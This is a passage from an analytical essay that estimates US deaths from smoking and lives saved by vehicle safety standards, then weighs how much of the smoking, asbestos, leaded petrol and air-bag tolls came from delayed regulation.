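Smokers differ from non-smokers in other ways that shorten lives, such as drinking more and having less money and schooling. Two teams adjusted for factors such as education, alcohol, high blood pressure and diabetes, and each found that the estimate of American smoking deaths changed by less than 1%. Similar adjustments cut the estimated effect of lead by 42%.

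In the American Cancer Society's first large cohort, in the 1950s, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers. Differences in diet or income are unlikely to produce a ratio that large. Confounding could explain a larger share of the excess in heart disease deaths, because the relative risk is much lower, particularly in old age. Some of smokers' excess deaths do come from other habits. In an Australian study, restricting the analysis to people who drank little or nothing reduced smokers' extra risk of dying from external causes, such as accidents, but did not eliminate it.

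Changes in the relative risks have had a larger effect on the count. Between 1959 and 2010, the risk of lung cancer rose tenfold for female smokers and doubled for male smokers, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Health Consequences of Smoking, Surgeon General fact sheet*. Later generations of women started younger, and ventilated filters may have led smokers to inhale more deeply. Fewer never-smokers were also dying of heart disease, which raises smokers' relative risk even if smoking does as much damage as before.

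The CDC therefore could not use one set of relative risks for all fifty years. For 1965–71 it took them from a 1959–65 cohort, for 1982–2004 from a 1982–88 cohort, and for the years between it used the midpoint of the two. For deaths from 2005 it switched to more recent cohorts and added diseases that researchers had newly tied to smoking. These changes in method alone raised the estimate of deaths among adult smokers in 2005–09 by 15%, from 382,000 a year to 437,400. The CDC did not revise the earlier years in the same way, so its figures for the 1990s and early 2000s are probably too low.

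The estimate of 480,000 US deaths a year may be too low, according to a study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Annual Number of Deaths Caused by Tobacco Use in the US*, because it covers only the 21 diseases that had been formally attributed to smoking. In a large study of British women, those diseases could not account for all the extra deaths among smokers. But counting every excess death would reintroduce the confounding that the list was partly meant to exclude.

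The CDC's formula also uses the share of people who smoke now, although most people killed by smoking in a given year started 30 to 50 years earlier. When smoking is declining, this understates the deaths. Richard Peto and colleagues instead estimate past smoking from lung cancer deaths, without using surveys. They subtract the lung cancer death rate among never-smokers from the population's rate, divide the result by the same excess in a group of known smokers, and use this ratio in place of $p$. For every other disease, they halve the extra risk from smoking to allow for confounding.

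One team applied both methods to American deaths in 2005. The CDC's formula gave 389,500 and Peto's gave 481,700, or 24% more, despite the halving. The U.S. Surgeon General described recent estimates as spanning a relatively narrow range of 440,000 to 500,000 a year, but those listed in the same appendix range from 338,000 for 2000 to 520,000 a year for 2002–06. The lowest came from researchers who controlled for many factors, including stress, exercise and seat-belt use, but they reported that the controls made only a modest difference. The figure for any single year is therefore probably accurate only to within about a fifth in either direction.

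The 20 million includes people who had done most of their smoking before the Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out in 1964, such as a man who took up cigarettes in 1925 and died of lung cancer in 1966. Deaths from smoking usually come 30 to 50 years after the smoker starts, so many of those who died in the 1970s and 1980s had also done most of their smoking by then. Only part of the toll would therefore have been avoided if everyone had stopped smoking in the 1960s.

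### Years of life lost

Smoking kills people earlier than they would otherwise have died. A death count gives equal weight to a death at 45 and one at 85. The alternative is to count years of life lost, which the CDC does by using the average number of years that people of the same age have left to live.

The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Impact of Smoking on Disease and the Benefits of Smoking Reduction*, part of the office's 2004 report, estimates that Americans lost about 5.5 million years of life to smoking annually in 1995–99, or 13.6 for each person who died. These figures exclude adults killed by second-hand smoke. If the average has held since 1965, the 18.4 million deaths since then that did not involve second-hand smoke represent about 250 million lost years of life. This is a crude extrapolation, because the mix of diseases and the ages at death both changed.

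The table adds together the published figures for men and women.

| Cause of death, 1995–99 | Deaths a year | Years of life lost a year | Years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 124,800 | 1,826,000 | 14.6 |
| Chronic airways obstruction | 64,700 | 706,400 | 10.9 |
| Heart disease, aged 65 and over | 52,800 | 459,600 | 8.7 |
| Heart disease, aged 35 to 64 | 29,200 | 700,500 | 24.0 |
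| Cancer of the larynx | 3,100 | 48,100 | 15.5 |
| Infant deaths | 970 | 73,270 | 75.5 |

Chronic airways obstruction, a disease in which damaged lungs gradually lose the ability to move air, killed more than twice as many people as heart disease killed before the age of 65, but the two groups of deaths resulted in almost the same number of lost years of life. Heart disease killed far more smokers after 65 than before, but the earlier deaths accounted for more lost years. Fewer than a thousand infant deaths accounted for more lost years than three times as many deaths from cancer of the larynx.

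Whether to rank by deaths or by years of life lost depends on whether one thinks a death matters equally at any age or cares about how much life people lose. Counting years also requires assuming that the person would otherwise have lived as long as the average American of that age, which might not be true of a smoker who also drank heavily.

Holford and colleagues estimated that tobacco control spared 8 million people an early death, and that these people gained about 157 million years of life, an average of 19.6 each.

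### Deaths each year now

The usual estimate of American deaths from smoking is still 480,000 a year, based on deaths in 2005–09. The total consists of 437,400 adult smokers and former smokers, about 41,300 adults who breathed second-hand smoke, about 1,000 infants and 620 people who died in fires.

Tang, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* that smoking accounted for at least one in seven adult deaths in 2020. About 3.4 million Americans died that year, so one in seven is again roughly 480,000. They mention the share as background and do not calculate it, so it may not be independent of the older figure.

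Tang and colleagues applied Peto's method to white Americans aged 30 to 79. Between 1992 and 2019, death rates from smoking fell among people with at least 12 years of education but rose among those with 11 or fewer. The researchers estimated that 3.2 million deaths would have been avoided if overall death rates among people with 12 years of education and among those with 11 or fewer had improved at the same yearly pace as among people with 13 or more. They attributed 63% of these deaths, or about 2 million, to smoking and 3% to opioids, which get much more attention.

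Part of the rise among the least educated must come from a change in the group's makeup. The number of white men with so little schooling fell by 68% between 1992 and 2024, and the number of women by 75%, so those who remain are probably poorer and sicker than the group was in 1992. Still, smoking rates fell more slowly among people with less education, which very likely made their death rates higher than they would otherwise have been.

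The newest world figures, from the Global Burden of Disease study for 2023, are 5.8 million deaths a year from smoking and 7.3 million from tobacco of all kinds, as cited in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Harms of Cigarette Smoking*. At that rate, tobacco kills as many people worldwide in three years as it killed in the United States in fifty. Smoking rates have fallen by 31% among men and 45% among women since 1990, but population growth has still raised the number of smokers, to about 1.1 billion.

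The campaign also repeats a well-known projection that tobacco will kill one billion people this century if current trends continue, up from 100 million in the last. That is an average of 10 million deaths a year. At the present 7.3 million a year, the total would be about 730 million, so the projection depends on a large rise in the yearly toll.

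## Road deaths before and after vehicle safety standards

Road deaths are easier to count than deaths from smoking, because the cause of death in a fatal crash is usually clear. Estimating how many victims would have survived in a safer car is harder.

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first federal standards for new cars took effect on 1 January 1968. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Kahane (2015) counts 270,056 deaths in cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) between 1960 and 1967. Yearly deaths rose from 28,183 to 39,327 over that period, mainly because Americans were driving 35% more miles. These figures exclude pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in heavy trucks, so total road deaths were higher.

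Safety standards would have prevented only some of those deaths. In 2012, after more than forty years of standards, 21,696 people still died in cars and light trucks.

Comparing yearly deaths before and after 1968 does not isolate the effect of the safety standards, because too much else changed. For example, occupant deaths fell by about a fifth between 1973 and 1974, from 38,739 to 31,145. Safer vehicles explain almost none of that drop, because by Kahane's estimate safety features saved about as many occupants in 1974 (2,463) as in 1973 (2,520). The energy crisis and the new national speed limit of 55 miles an hour are much more likely explanations.

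### Removing safety features one at a time

Kahane uses recorded deaths to estimate how many more there would have been in less safe vehicles. NHTSA has recorded every fatal crash in the country since 1975. For each occupant death, he works out which safety features the vehicle had and how much each one reduces the risk of dying in that kind of crash. He then removes the features from the calculation, newest first, until the vehicle is only as safe as one built in 1955, the year before carmakers began to offer lap belts.

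NHTSA estimated the size of each reduction in studies comparing vehicles built just before a feature arrived with vehicles built just after. The agency had published 82 evaluations of its standards and related features by 2014. Kahane counts only features that reduced deaths by a statistically significant amount.

His worked example goes forwards from 1,000 drivers killed in frontal crashes with other vehicles, all in cars with 1960 technology and none wearing a seat belt.

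| Feature added | Cut in the risk of death | Drivers killed | Lives saved by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | |
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point seat belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The three features together save 619 of the 1,000 drivers. Adding up their percentages would overstate the total at 794, because an air bag cannot save someone the belt has already saved.

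With real crash records the calculation runs backwards. Suppose that a belted driver died in a frontal crash in a car with all three features. Dividing by the share of drivers who still die after each improvement gives

$$\frac{1}{(1-0.253)(1-0.42)(1-0.121)} \approx 2.63$$

One recorded death therefore corresponds to about 2.63 deaths that would have occurred in 1960 cars with unbelted drivers, so about 1.63 lives were saved. Kahane repeats this calculation for every recorded occupant death and adds up the results. He admits that this is "a leap of faith", in that nobody can identify the people who survived.

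Estimates of lives saved are quite sensitive to the assumed cut in the risk of death. Kahane uses 45% for three-point belts in cars generally, which means that for every 100 belted occupants who died, belts saved 82 others. If the true cut were 35%, they would have saved only 54, about a third fewer.

If the police wrongly recorded unbelted victims as belted, the calculation would overstate the number of lives that belts saved. Belt use is missing from the records for 14% of the deaths, so Kahane estimated it from details such as the victim's age and the type of crash. NHTSA believes the reports on people who died are accurate, because they are consistent with the belt use observed in surveys.

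The order of removal affects how he divides the credit but not the total. If a belt worked equally well in a car with a rigid steering column, counting it first would credit it with 420 of the 619 lives instead of 369, leaving fewer for the column that replaced the rigid one.

### The lives saved from 1960 to 2012

Kahane estimates that safety features saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. About 2,900 of those saved were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists whom vehicles avoided hitting because of better brakes or stability control, and the rest were occupants of cars and light trucks. Over the same period 1,712,855 occupants died, so the features prevented about a quarter of the deaths that would otherwise have happened.

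Seat belts saved 329,715 of the 613,501 lives, more than everything else put together. Energy-absorbing steering columns come next with 79,989, followed by frontal air bags with 42,856 and better door locks with 42,135. Belts work only when people wear them, so their figure includes the effect of state laws and campaigns as well as the equipment.

Most of the benefit came late. The features saved 816 lives in 1968, 4,040 in 1978 and 27,621 in 2012, and the last ten of the 53 years account for 46% of all the lives saved. The benefit grew slowly partly because old cars stay on the road for years and many people did not wear seat belts until states required them to in the 1980s. The figures for 1960 to 1974 are rougher because the national crash records begin in 1975, but those years account for only about 14,400 of the lives saved.

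### Why deaths per mile fell further than the risk index

Kahane also expresses his results as a risk index for the average vehicle on the road, which is 100 minus the percentage of deaths that safety features prevented that year. The index fell from 99.6 in 1960 to 44 in 2012. This means the same person driving the same miles on the same roads would have been 56% less likely to die in the average vehicle on the road in 2012 than in the average one in 1960.

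Occupant deaths per mile fell by 81% over the same period. The rest of the fall is not 81 minus 56, or 25 points, because the two causes multiply. Kahane calculates that everything other than the vehicle reduced the death rate by 57%:

$$1 - (1-0.56)\times(1-0.57) \approx 0.81$$

Safer vehicles and everything else therefore contributed almost equally, but at different times. The table shows the actual number of deaths per 100 million miles and Kahane's estimate of what it would have been without the safety features.

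| Year | Occupant deaths per 100 million miles | Estimated rate without safety features | Vehicle risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4.26 | 4.28 | 100 |
| 1966 | 4.57 | 4.61 | 99 |
| 1975 | 2.54 | 2.78 | 91 |
| 1983 | 1.92 | 2.19 | 87 |
| 2007 | 1.08 | 2.20 | 49 |
| 2012 | 0.82 | 1.86 | 44 |

Between 1966 and 1983 the death rate fell by 58%. It would have fallen by 52% without any improvement in vehicles, so most of the decline after the 1966 act was due to other efforts or to chance.

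Deaths per mile also fell because driving shifted to safer roads. Interstate highways carried 3.7% of American traffic in 1960 and 24.3% in 2010, and their death rate per mile is half that of other major roads. People also moved from the countryside to cities and suburbs, where driving a mile on the same class of road is about half as dangerous.

The mix of drivers also changed. Women aged 50 or under are involved in 40% fewer fatal crashes per mile than men of the same age, and women rose from 42% of licensed drivers in 1965 to 50% in 2010. An 18-year-old driver is two and a half times as likely per mile to be in a fatal crash as a 30-year-old of the same sex. The baby boomers reached driving age in the 1960s and were past their most dangerous years by the late 1970s. Under-25s fell from 22% of licensed drivers in 1969 to 13% in 2009.

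Better emergency medicine and action against drunk driving also helped, although Kahane does not estimate how much each factor contributed. Some of these changes, such as the speed limit and the drunk-driving laws, were themselves corrections. Others, such as the aging of the baby boomers, would have lowered the death rate even if nobody had noticed the harm.

Because the reductions multiply, the number of lives credited to safer vehicles also depends on the order in which the changes are counted. At the 1960 death rate, about 113,000 occupants would have died in the miles that Americans drove in 2012. Other changes reduced that to 49,214, and safer vehicles reduced it again to 21,696, saving about 27,500 lives. Counting the vehicle improvements first would credit them with about 63,000. Kahane's smaller number is the right one for estimating what would happen if carmakers removed the safety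 features from today's cars.

### What safer cars could have saved in 1960

Applying the 56% to the 28,183 occupants who died in 1960 suggests that the average vehicle of 2012 would have saved about 15,800 of them. Unsafe cars killed those people in the sense that a 2012 vehicle would have saved them, but nobody could have built one in 1960. Of the features in Kahane's list, lap belts were almost the only one on sale.

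| Feature | First offered in cars | In at least half of new cars | Federal standard took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap belts, front seats | 1956 | 1962 | 1968 |
| Improved door locks | about 1962 | 1965 | 1968 |
| Three-point belts, front seats | 1963 | 1974 | 1973 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 1967 | 1967 | 1968 |
| Side door beams | 1969 | 1973 | 1973 |
| Frontal air bags | 1985 | 1992 | 1987–90 |
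| Curtain and side air bags | 1996 | 2006 | 2011–15 |
| Electronic stability control | 1998 | 2010 | 2009–12 |

The 1983 fleet makes a fairer comparison. By then most vehicles had the improvements of the 1960s and early 1970s, and fewer than 15% of people wore seat belts. Safety features were preventing 12.5% of occupant deaths. The same percentage of the 1960 toll is about 3,500 people, but that figure includes lives saved by safer steering columns and door beams, which carmakers had not yet introduced in 1960.

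Seat belts complicate this estimate because they existed early and account for over half of the lives saved. If every occupant in 1960 had worn a three-point belt, a 45% cut in risk would have saved about 12,700 lives. But carmakers did not fit these belts until three years later, and most Americans were not willing to wear them for decades. The figure of 15,800 is therefore an upper limit that no government of the time could have reached. New equipment alone could probably have saved a few thousand lives a year.

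### Required and voluntary features

NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* extends the count to 2019. The agency claims that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 onwards, along with 49 million non-fatal injuries.

The new count of lives saved differs from the earlier one by only about 400 for the years both cover, 1968 to 2012. Both rely on NHTSA's evaluations of each feature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of the increase in the total comes from the new count's seven extra years, in which safety features saved about 249,000 people.

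*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, credits the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) with saving 552,174 lives, or 64% of a total of about 861,000. It attributes the other 309,000 or so to features that carmakers fitted voluntarily. The press release credits the standards with the whole total, which overstates their effect by more than half.

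The monetary benefits split in almost the same way. Simons and colleagues estimate that all the features produced a net benefit of $16.3 trillion in 2019 dollars, after about $1 trillion in costs, and credit 63% of it to the standards. Most of this benefit is not cash savings. They value each prevented death at $11.3 million, of which $9.7 million is for the victim's lost quality of life. Counting only economic costs, such as medical care and lost work, the net benefit is $2.7 trillion, and the standards' share is again 63%.

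The standards accounted for 143 of the 812 lives saved in 1968, or 18%, because so many of the vehicles with safety features predated the rules. Their share passed half in 1986 and reached 69% in 2019.

Dividing credit for safety features between government standards and voluntary action requires guessing what carmakers would have done without the standards. Energy-absorbing steering columns first appeared in 1967 models, and at least half of new cars had them that year. The standard took effect in January 1968, but Congress had passed the act in 1966, so carmakers were probably already preparing for the rule. Counting those early columns as voluntary would understate the government's role. The government may get too much credit for curtain and side air bags. More than half of new cars had one or the other by 2006, about five years before the standard began to take effect, and carmakers might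 have fitted them to most of the others anyway.

Public pressure from published crash-test results also led carmakers to make some voluntary improvements. NHTSA has published these results for new cars since 1979, and Kahane counts the improvements that carmakers made for belted occupants in connection with the tests.

### Whether safer cars made people drive worse

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drive more dangerously, so extra crashes offset some or all of the lives the standards save. Kahane's total is open to this objection because he assumes that people would have driven just as far, and in the same way, without the safety features. His figures for belts and air bags measure a person's chance of surviving a given kind of crash, so they would not include the effect of any increase in crashes among protected drivers.

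The objection is weaker for features that prevent crashes, such as stability control and better brakes. Kahane points out that NHTSA's studies of those features usually cover several years of crashes, long enough for drivers to adapt. Any riskier driving would already have reduced the estimated benefit.

If riskier driving had completely cancelled out the benefit of belts and air bags, the estimated national death rate without safety features should have risen as the features spread. Between 1983 and 2007 the vehicle risk index fell from 87 to 49. To offset that drop, the estimated rate without safety features would have had to rise from 2.19 to about 3.9 deaths per 100 million miles, but in 2007 it was 2.20.

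Riskier driving is unlikely to have cancelled out the whole benefit of the standards, because other improvements would then have had to cut deaths per mile by 44% on their own. Peltzman's defenders could point to the decline in drunk driving in this period, but there were also more elderly drivers, and more SUVs and pickups that rolled over easily.

A partial offset is much harder to rule out. Suppose better roads, better medicine and less drunk driving would have cut the rate by a fifth between 1983 and 2007, but riskier driving cancelled out that reduction. The features would then have prevented 38% of deaths in 2007 instead of 51%, and saved about 18,000 people that year instead of 30,000.

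The best evidence for Peltzman in these figures comes from 1984 to 1988, when new state laws got millions of people to buckle up. The share of deaths that safety features prevented rose from 14% to 25%. With no other change, deaths per 100 million miles should have fallen from 1.90 to about 1.66, but they fell only to 1.83. Kahane links the late-1980s rise in deaths that would have occurred without safety features to prosperity, which brings more driving for pleasure. Later figures support him. By 1992 the death rate without safety features had fallen from 2.43 to 2.02, while the share of deaths prevented had risen to 30%. If belts had made people reckless, that rate should have stayed high.

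These rates cover only people inside cars and light trucks, so they cannot settle whether drivers who felt safer killed more pedestrians and cyclists, which is part of the objection.

Kahane estimates that without safety features, occupant deaths would have passed 61,000 in 2005, and he acknowledges that the public might not have tolerated that many. Voters might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed off the roads on weekend nights. Those responses would have prevented some of the 613,501 deaths, although he doubts they would have done so as efficiently as the safety features did.

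There are therefore two behavioural reasons to think the total is somewhat too high, but neither comes close to explaining all of it. The death rate halved after 1983 while the rate without safety features barely changed, which is very difficult to explain unless safer vehicles and seat belts caused most of the drop.

### Road deaths now

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than the 39,254 who died in 2024. Despite the title, the rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles was the second-lowest on record. These figures include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so they are not comparable with the 28,183 vehicle occupants who died in 1960.

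The newest estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is that 16,750 people died on American roads between January and June 2026, down from 17,175 in the same months of 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches that of 2025, the year's total will be about 36,000.

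## How much of each toll was caused by delay

The tolls counted so far include harm that earlier action could not have prevented. Some of the smokers who died in 1970 were past help before anyone could have warned them, and no government could have put 2012 cars on the road in 1960. The share of each toll caused by delay depends on when the evidence justified action and what action was possible then.

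These are the main candidate dates, along with the corrections that followed.

| Harm | Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | After the deaths of workers who made the lead additive, the US Surgeon General held a conference. Critics warned of slow poisoning of the public but had no measurements of it. |
| | 1965 | The geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. |
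| | 1973 | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered the first cuts in the lead content of petrol. |
| | 1996 | The ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect. |
| Cigarettes | 1950 | Five studies linked smoking to lung cancer. |
| | 1957–59 | Official bodies in Britain and the United States named smoking as a cause. |
| | 1962 | Britain's Royal College of Physicians reached the same conclusion. |
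| | 1964 | So did an expert committee advising the US Surgeon General. |
| Cars | 1940s and 1950s | Crash researchers showed that people survive violent impacts if something restrains them and spreads the force. |
| | 1956 | Carmakers began to sell lap belts as an option. |
| | 1968 | The first federal standards took effect. |

### Which warning to count for cigarettes

The 1950 studies compared lung cancer patients with similar people without the disease and found far more smoking among the patients. According to *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014), scientists disputed both the method and the result. Other possible explanations for the rise in lung cancer included industrial pollution, car exhaust and the tarring of roads. Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who helped establish the case against cigarettes, had expected the cause to be road tar.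 So a government that waited in 1950 was not unreasonable.

By 1954, waiting was harder to defend. Researchers had begun following large groups of smokers and non-smokers forward in time, which avoided the main weaknesses of the earlier design, and the results agreed with the earlier findings. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* gives 1954 as the year scientists considered the link proven.

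Official statements came three years later, in 1957, when the British Medical Research Council attributed much of the increase in lung cancer to smoking and an American study group called the link causal. Leroy Burney, the US Surgeon General, said that year that the evidence increasingly pointed to "excessive smoking" as one of the causes. In 1959 he called smoking the principal factor, according to *Historical Perspective, Overview, and Conclusions*, the opening chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report. The Surgeon General's 1964 report confirmed what four groups of reviewers had already concluded, so 1957 is the most defensible warning date, and counting the delay from 1964 leaves out seven years.

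### Lung cancer deaths if smoking had ended in 1965

*Impact of Reduced Tobacco Smoking on Lung Cancer Mortality* (Moolgavkar, Holford and colleagues, 2012) provides the best estimate of what faster action could have achieved. Six research groups separately modeled how smoking leads to lung cancer, using the same simulated histories of when Americans born between 1890 and 1970 started smoking, how much they smoked and when they quit.

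Each group then estimated lung cancer deaths among people aged 30 to 84 under three scenarios:

- People smoked as they actually did.
- People went on smoking as if tobacco control had never happened. For this the researchers used the quitting rates of people born in 1900–04, who had known little about the dangers for most of their lives.
- Every smoker quit for good in 1965 and nobody took it up afterwards.

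By the average of the six models, the actual decline in smoking prevented 795,851 lung cancer deaths between 1975 and 2000, while ending all smoking in 1965 would have prevented 2,504,042. The difference is about 1.7 million deaths, or 55% of the 3.1 million lung cancer deaths among Americans in the age range studied during those years. The other 1.4 million would have happened anyway, because of cigarettes smoked before 1965 or for reasons unrelated to smoking.

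The difference ranges from 1.6 to 1.8 million across the six models. These estimates are close, but the models all use the same smoking histories, and five of the six use the same type of cancer model. The researchers also found that their lung cancer rates for a country without smoking looked high compared with recent research on people who had never smoked. If the true rates are lower, more than 1.7 million of the deaths were avoidable.

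Nobody could have ended smoking in 1965, when 40% of adults smoked. Moolgavkar and colleagues chose the scenario because it is transparent and unambiguous, and they call it the best imaginable outcome. The 1.7 million is therefore a ceiling on what action in 1964 could have achieved against lung cancer by 2000.

Under the strict definition, by contrast, the delay toll is zero if the warning date is 1957. Moolgavkar and colleagues date the first changes in smoking to the mid-1950s, so the correction had already begun before the warning.

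If the warning is dated to 1950, the correction began about five years late. Had the same decline started five years earlier, the deaths avoided in any year would have been roughly those actually avoided five years later. The total for 1975–2000 would then include the deaths avoided in 2001–05 but not those avoided in 1975–79. Americans avoided about 70,000 lung cancer deaths in 2000, compared with an average of 17,000 a year between 1975 and 1990. If the yearly number stayed at 70,000 after 2000, the delay caused about 300,000 deaths. This estimate is rough because it ignores population changes.

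Delay clearly added to the toll, because the correction started early but went very slowly, with 29% of adults still smoking in 1987. The lung cancer toll of delay probably lies between 300,000 and 1.7 million, depending on how fast smoking would have fallen if governments had brought in tobacco taxes, advertising limits and smoke-free rules in the late 1950s instead of decades later. That range covers only one disease. Moolgavkar and colleagues say that their numbers greatly underestimate the overall effect of tobacco control, partly because they leave out heart disease.

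### An earlier asbestos ban in the Netherlands

The Dutch estimate for asbestos uses a more realistic counterfactual, the same ban at an earlier date. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 people. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, so the 28-year delay accounts for almost two-thirds of the expected toll. The earlier ban would also have saved 41 billion of the expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

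The share is this large because asbestos imports into the European Union didn't peak until the mid-1970s. A ban in 1965 would have prevented most of the exposure that is killing people now. That is a reasonable date to use, since most experts had accepted by 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

The estimate comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had an interest in a large number, and the total of 52,600 looks too high. Ruers (2025), in *Asbest doodt. Nog steeds* ("Asbestos kills. Still"), counts well over 16,000 Dutch victims of mesothelioma between 1969 and 2023, with 550 to 600 more each year, which would bring the total to more than 20,000 by 2030. Mesothelioma accounts for a little over half of the roughly 1,000 asbestos deaths the Dutch government counts each year, which suggests 35,000 or more asbestos deaths in all. The 1999 total may include people living with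 asbestosis. If the two-thirds share attributed to delay is right, the delay killed 23,000 people or more.

A ban in 1965 would also have been harder to carry out than one in 1993. Gee and Greenberg write that substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and for some much earlier, since many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1965 a government would probably have had to exempt some products for a few years, which would have made the saving somewhat smaller.

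### A ceiling for lead

For leaded petrol, the losses that McFarland and colleagues estimate for each group of birth years set a limit on what action in the 1960s could have saved. Suppose the United States had removed all lead from petrol by 1966, a year after Patterson's paper. The Americans born in the next ten years lost, in total,

$$20.8 \text{ million} \times 5.9 \; + \; 20.3 \text{ million} \times 5.7 \; \approx \; 239 \text{ million IQ points}$$

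The phase-out could have saved those people that much at most, and would have saved them somewhat less because petrol was not their only source of lead. By McFarland and colleagues' curve and Gould's slopes, lead from other sources would still have taken at least 24 million points from people born in these ten years, which lowers the maximum to about 215 million. The calculation leaves out children born after 1975, who would also have gained.

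Refiners could not have removed the lead in a single year, because they needed time to produce enough petrol that ran smoothly without it. A more realistic counterfactual starts the same phase-out ten years sooner, so that children's exposure begins to fall in the mid-1960s instead of the mid-1970s. Each year's children would then have had the lead levels of children born ten years later. When the gains for all the years are added up, most of the terms cancel, leaving the loss from ten years of births at the peak minus the loss from ten years of births at today's low level, or about 220 million points.

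The two counterfactuals give nearly the same number by coincidence, and they spread the gain over different children. With the smaller slope that Crawfurd and colleagues prefer, the delay toll would be about 150 million.

Both calculations use a warning date of 1965. Starting from 1925 would add nearly all the loss that leaded petrol caused in the following forty years. Action was possible in 1925 because engineers already knew that blending alcohol into petrol also stopped engines from knocking, though it cost more. But the evidence of harm was much weaker than in 1965. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, and Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, warned the 1925 conference about the danger to the public. The committee that followed tested a few hundred men, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research.

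### Twenty years of argument over air bags

By 1983, safety features were preventing 12.5% of deaths in cars. If every vehicle on the road from 1960 to 1967 had been as safe as the 1983 fleet, the features would have saved about 34,000 of the 270,000 occupants who died. Delay must have caused fewer deaths than that in those years, because some of the features did not exist yet.

The air bag is a better case, because regulators ordered it but did not get it for two decades. Center for Effective Government's *Airbags Have Saved Tens of Thousands of Americans* gives the advocates' account. In November 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered air bags in new cars by 1974. Ford proposed a cheaper device that kept a car from starting until the belts were fastened, and every large carmaker except General Motors sued. After Ford executives met President Nixon in 1971,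 the government postponed the air bag requirement until 1977 and accepted the device in the meantime.

Congress then banned rules requiring the device and, according to LSU Law Center, gave itself a veto over any later rule of this kind. The Carter administration issued a new rule in 1977. The Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981, lost in the Supreme Court in 1983 and issued another in 1984, which required full compliance by the 1990 models.

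The Center for Effective Government estimates that the delay in requiring air bags caused 90,000 deaths. It takes 45,000 road deaths a year, assumes that 90% happened in front seats, applies NHTSA's estimate that air bags cut the risk of death by 11%, and multiplies by twenty years. This is too high. The 45,000 includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom air bags do not protect. With Kahane's average of about 32,000 deaths a year in cars and light trucks, the same calculation gives 64,000. The Center also assumes that every car on the road would have had air bags in 1974, but a rule for new cars would have taken many years to reach the whole fleet.

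As with lead, the phase-in cancels out of the comparison, so the long-run toll of a delay is the number of years lost multiplied by the lives saved each year once nearly every car has the feature. Legal Reader reports NHTSA's estimate that frontal air bags save about 2,500 lives a year. At that rate, moving the deadline from 1974 to 1990 led to about 40,000 deaths. A range of 40,000 to 64,000 is easier to defend than 90,000, and both are far below claims made at the time. When Transportation Secretary William Coleman postponed the decision again in the 1970s, Nader claimed in *Why the Delay in Saving Lives* that air bags could save over 10,000 people a year.

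The history of seat belts may lower the figure further. The government promised to cancel the 1984 rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. Only 13% of people wore belts at the time, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*. Advocates saw the promise as an attempt to block air bags, but it gave carmakers a strong reason to support belt laws. Between 1984 and 1988, as states passed those laws, the share of deaths that safety features prevented rose by 11 percentage points, about as much as putting air bags in every car would have achieved. If an air-bag rule in 1974 had removed the pressure for belt laws and delayed them by several years, the delay could have offset much of the rule's benefit.

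Comparisons between countries suggest that the United States lost more lives through its wider road-safety policy than through the air-bag delay alone. According to Science Serving Society, road deaths fell by 16% in the United States between 1979 and 2002, and by 46% to 51% in Britain, Canada and Australia. Had American deaths fallen by 46%, the toll in 2002 would have been about 36% lower. These are raw counts, so faster growth in population and traffic may explain part of the gap.

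### Honest doubt and organised resistance

The tobacco companies left the clearest evidence of deliberate delay. In December 1953 their executives met and, with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, agreed to set up a joint research body and publish a "Frank Statement" across the country professing their commitment to public health. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, their strategy over the following decades was to deny the harm, discredit the evidence and pay for research meant to draw attention away from cigarettes. Alberg and colleagues write that internal company records show the industry knew the evidence was true while it told the public the question was still open. The industry also funded prominent scientific critics, including the statistician R. A. Fisher.

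The delay caused by the campaign is much harder to measure. Cigarette consumption dipped in 1953–54 as people read about the cancer research, then rose sharply, to about 4,400 cigarettes per adult a year in the early 1960s. That pattern is consistent with a successful campaign, but smokers were also addicted, and few doctors pressed them to stop. The American Medical Association stopped taking cigarette advertisements in 1954 mainly because of the health claims in them. Drug companies had reportedly complained that the association checked their claims but not the cigarette makers'.

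Even after the 1964 report, Congress required warnings only on cigarette packs, starting in 1966, although the Federal Trade Commission had proposed them for advertisements too. Sixteen years passed between the first strong studies and the first pack label. Honest doubt explains perhaps the first four to seven of those years, and resistance and slow politics explain the rest.

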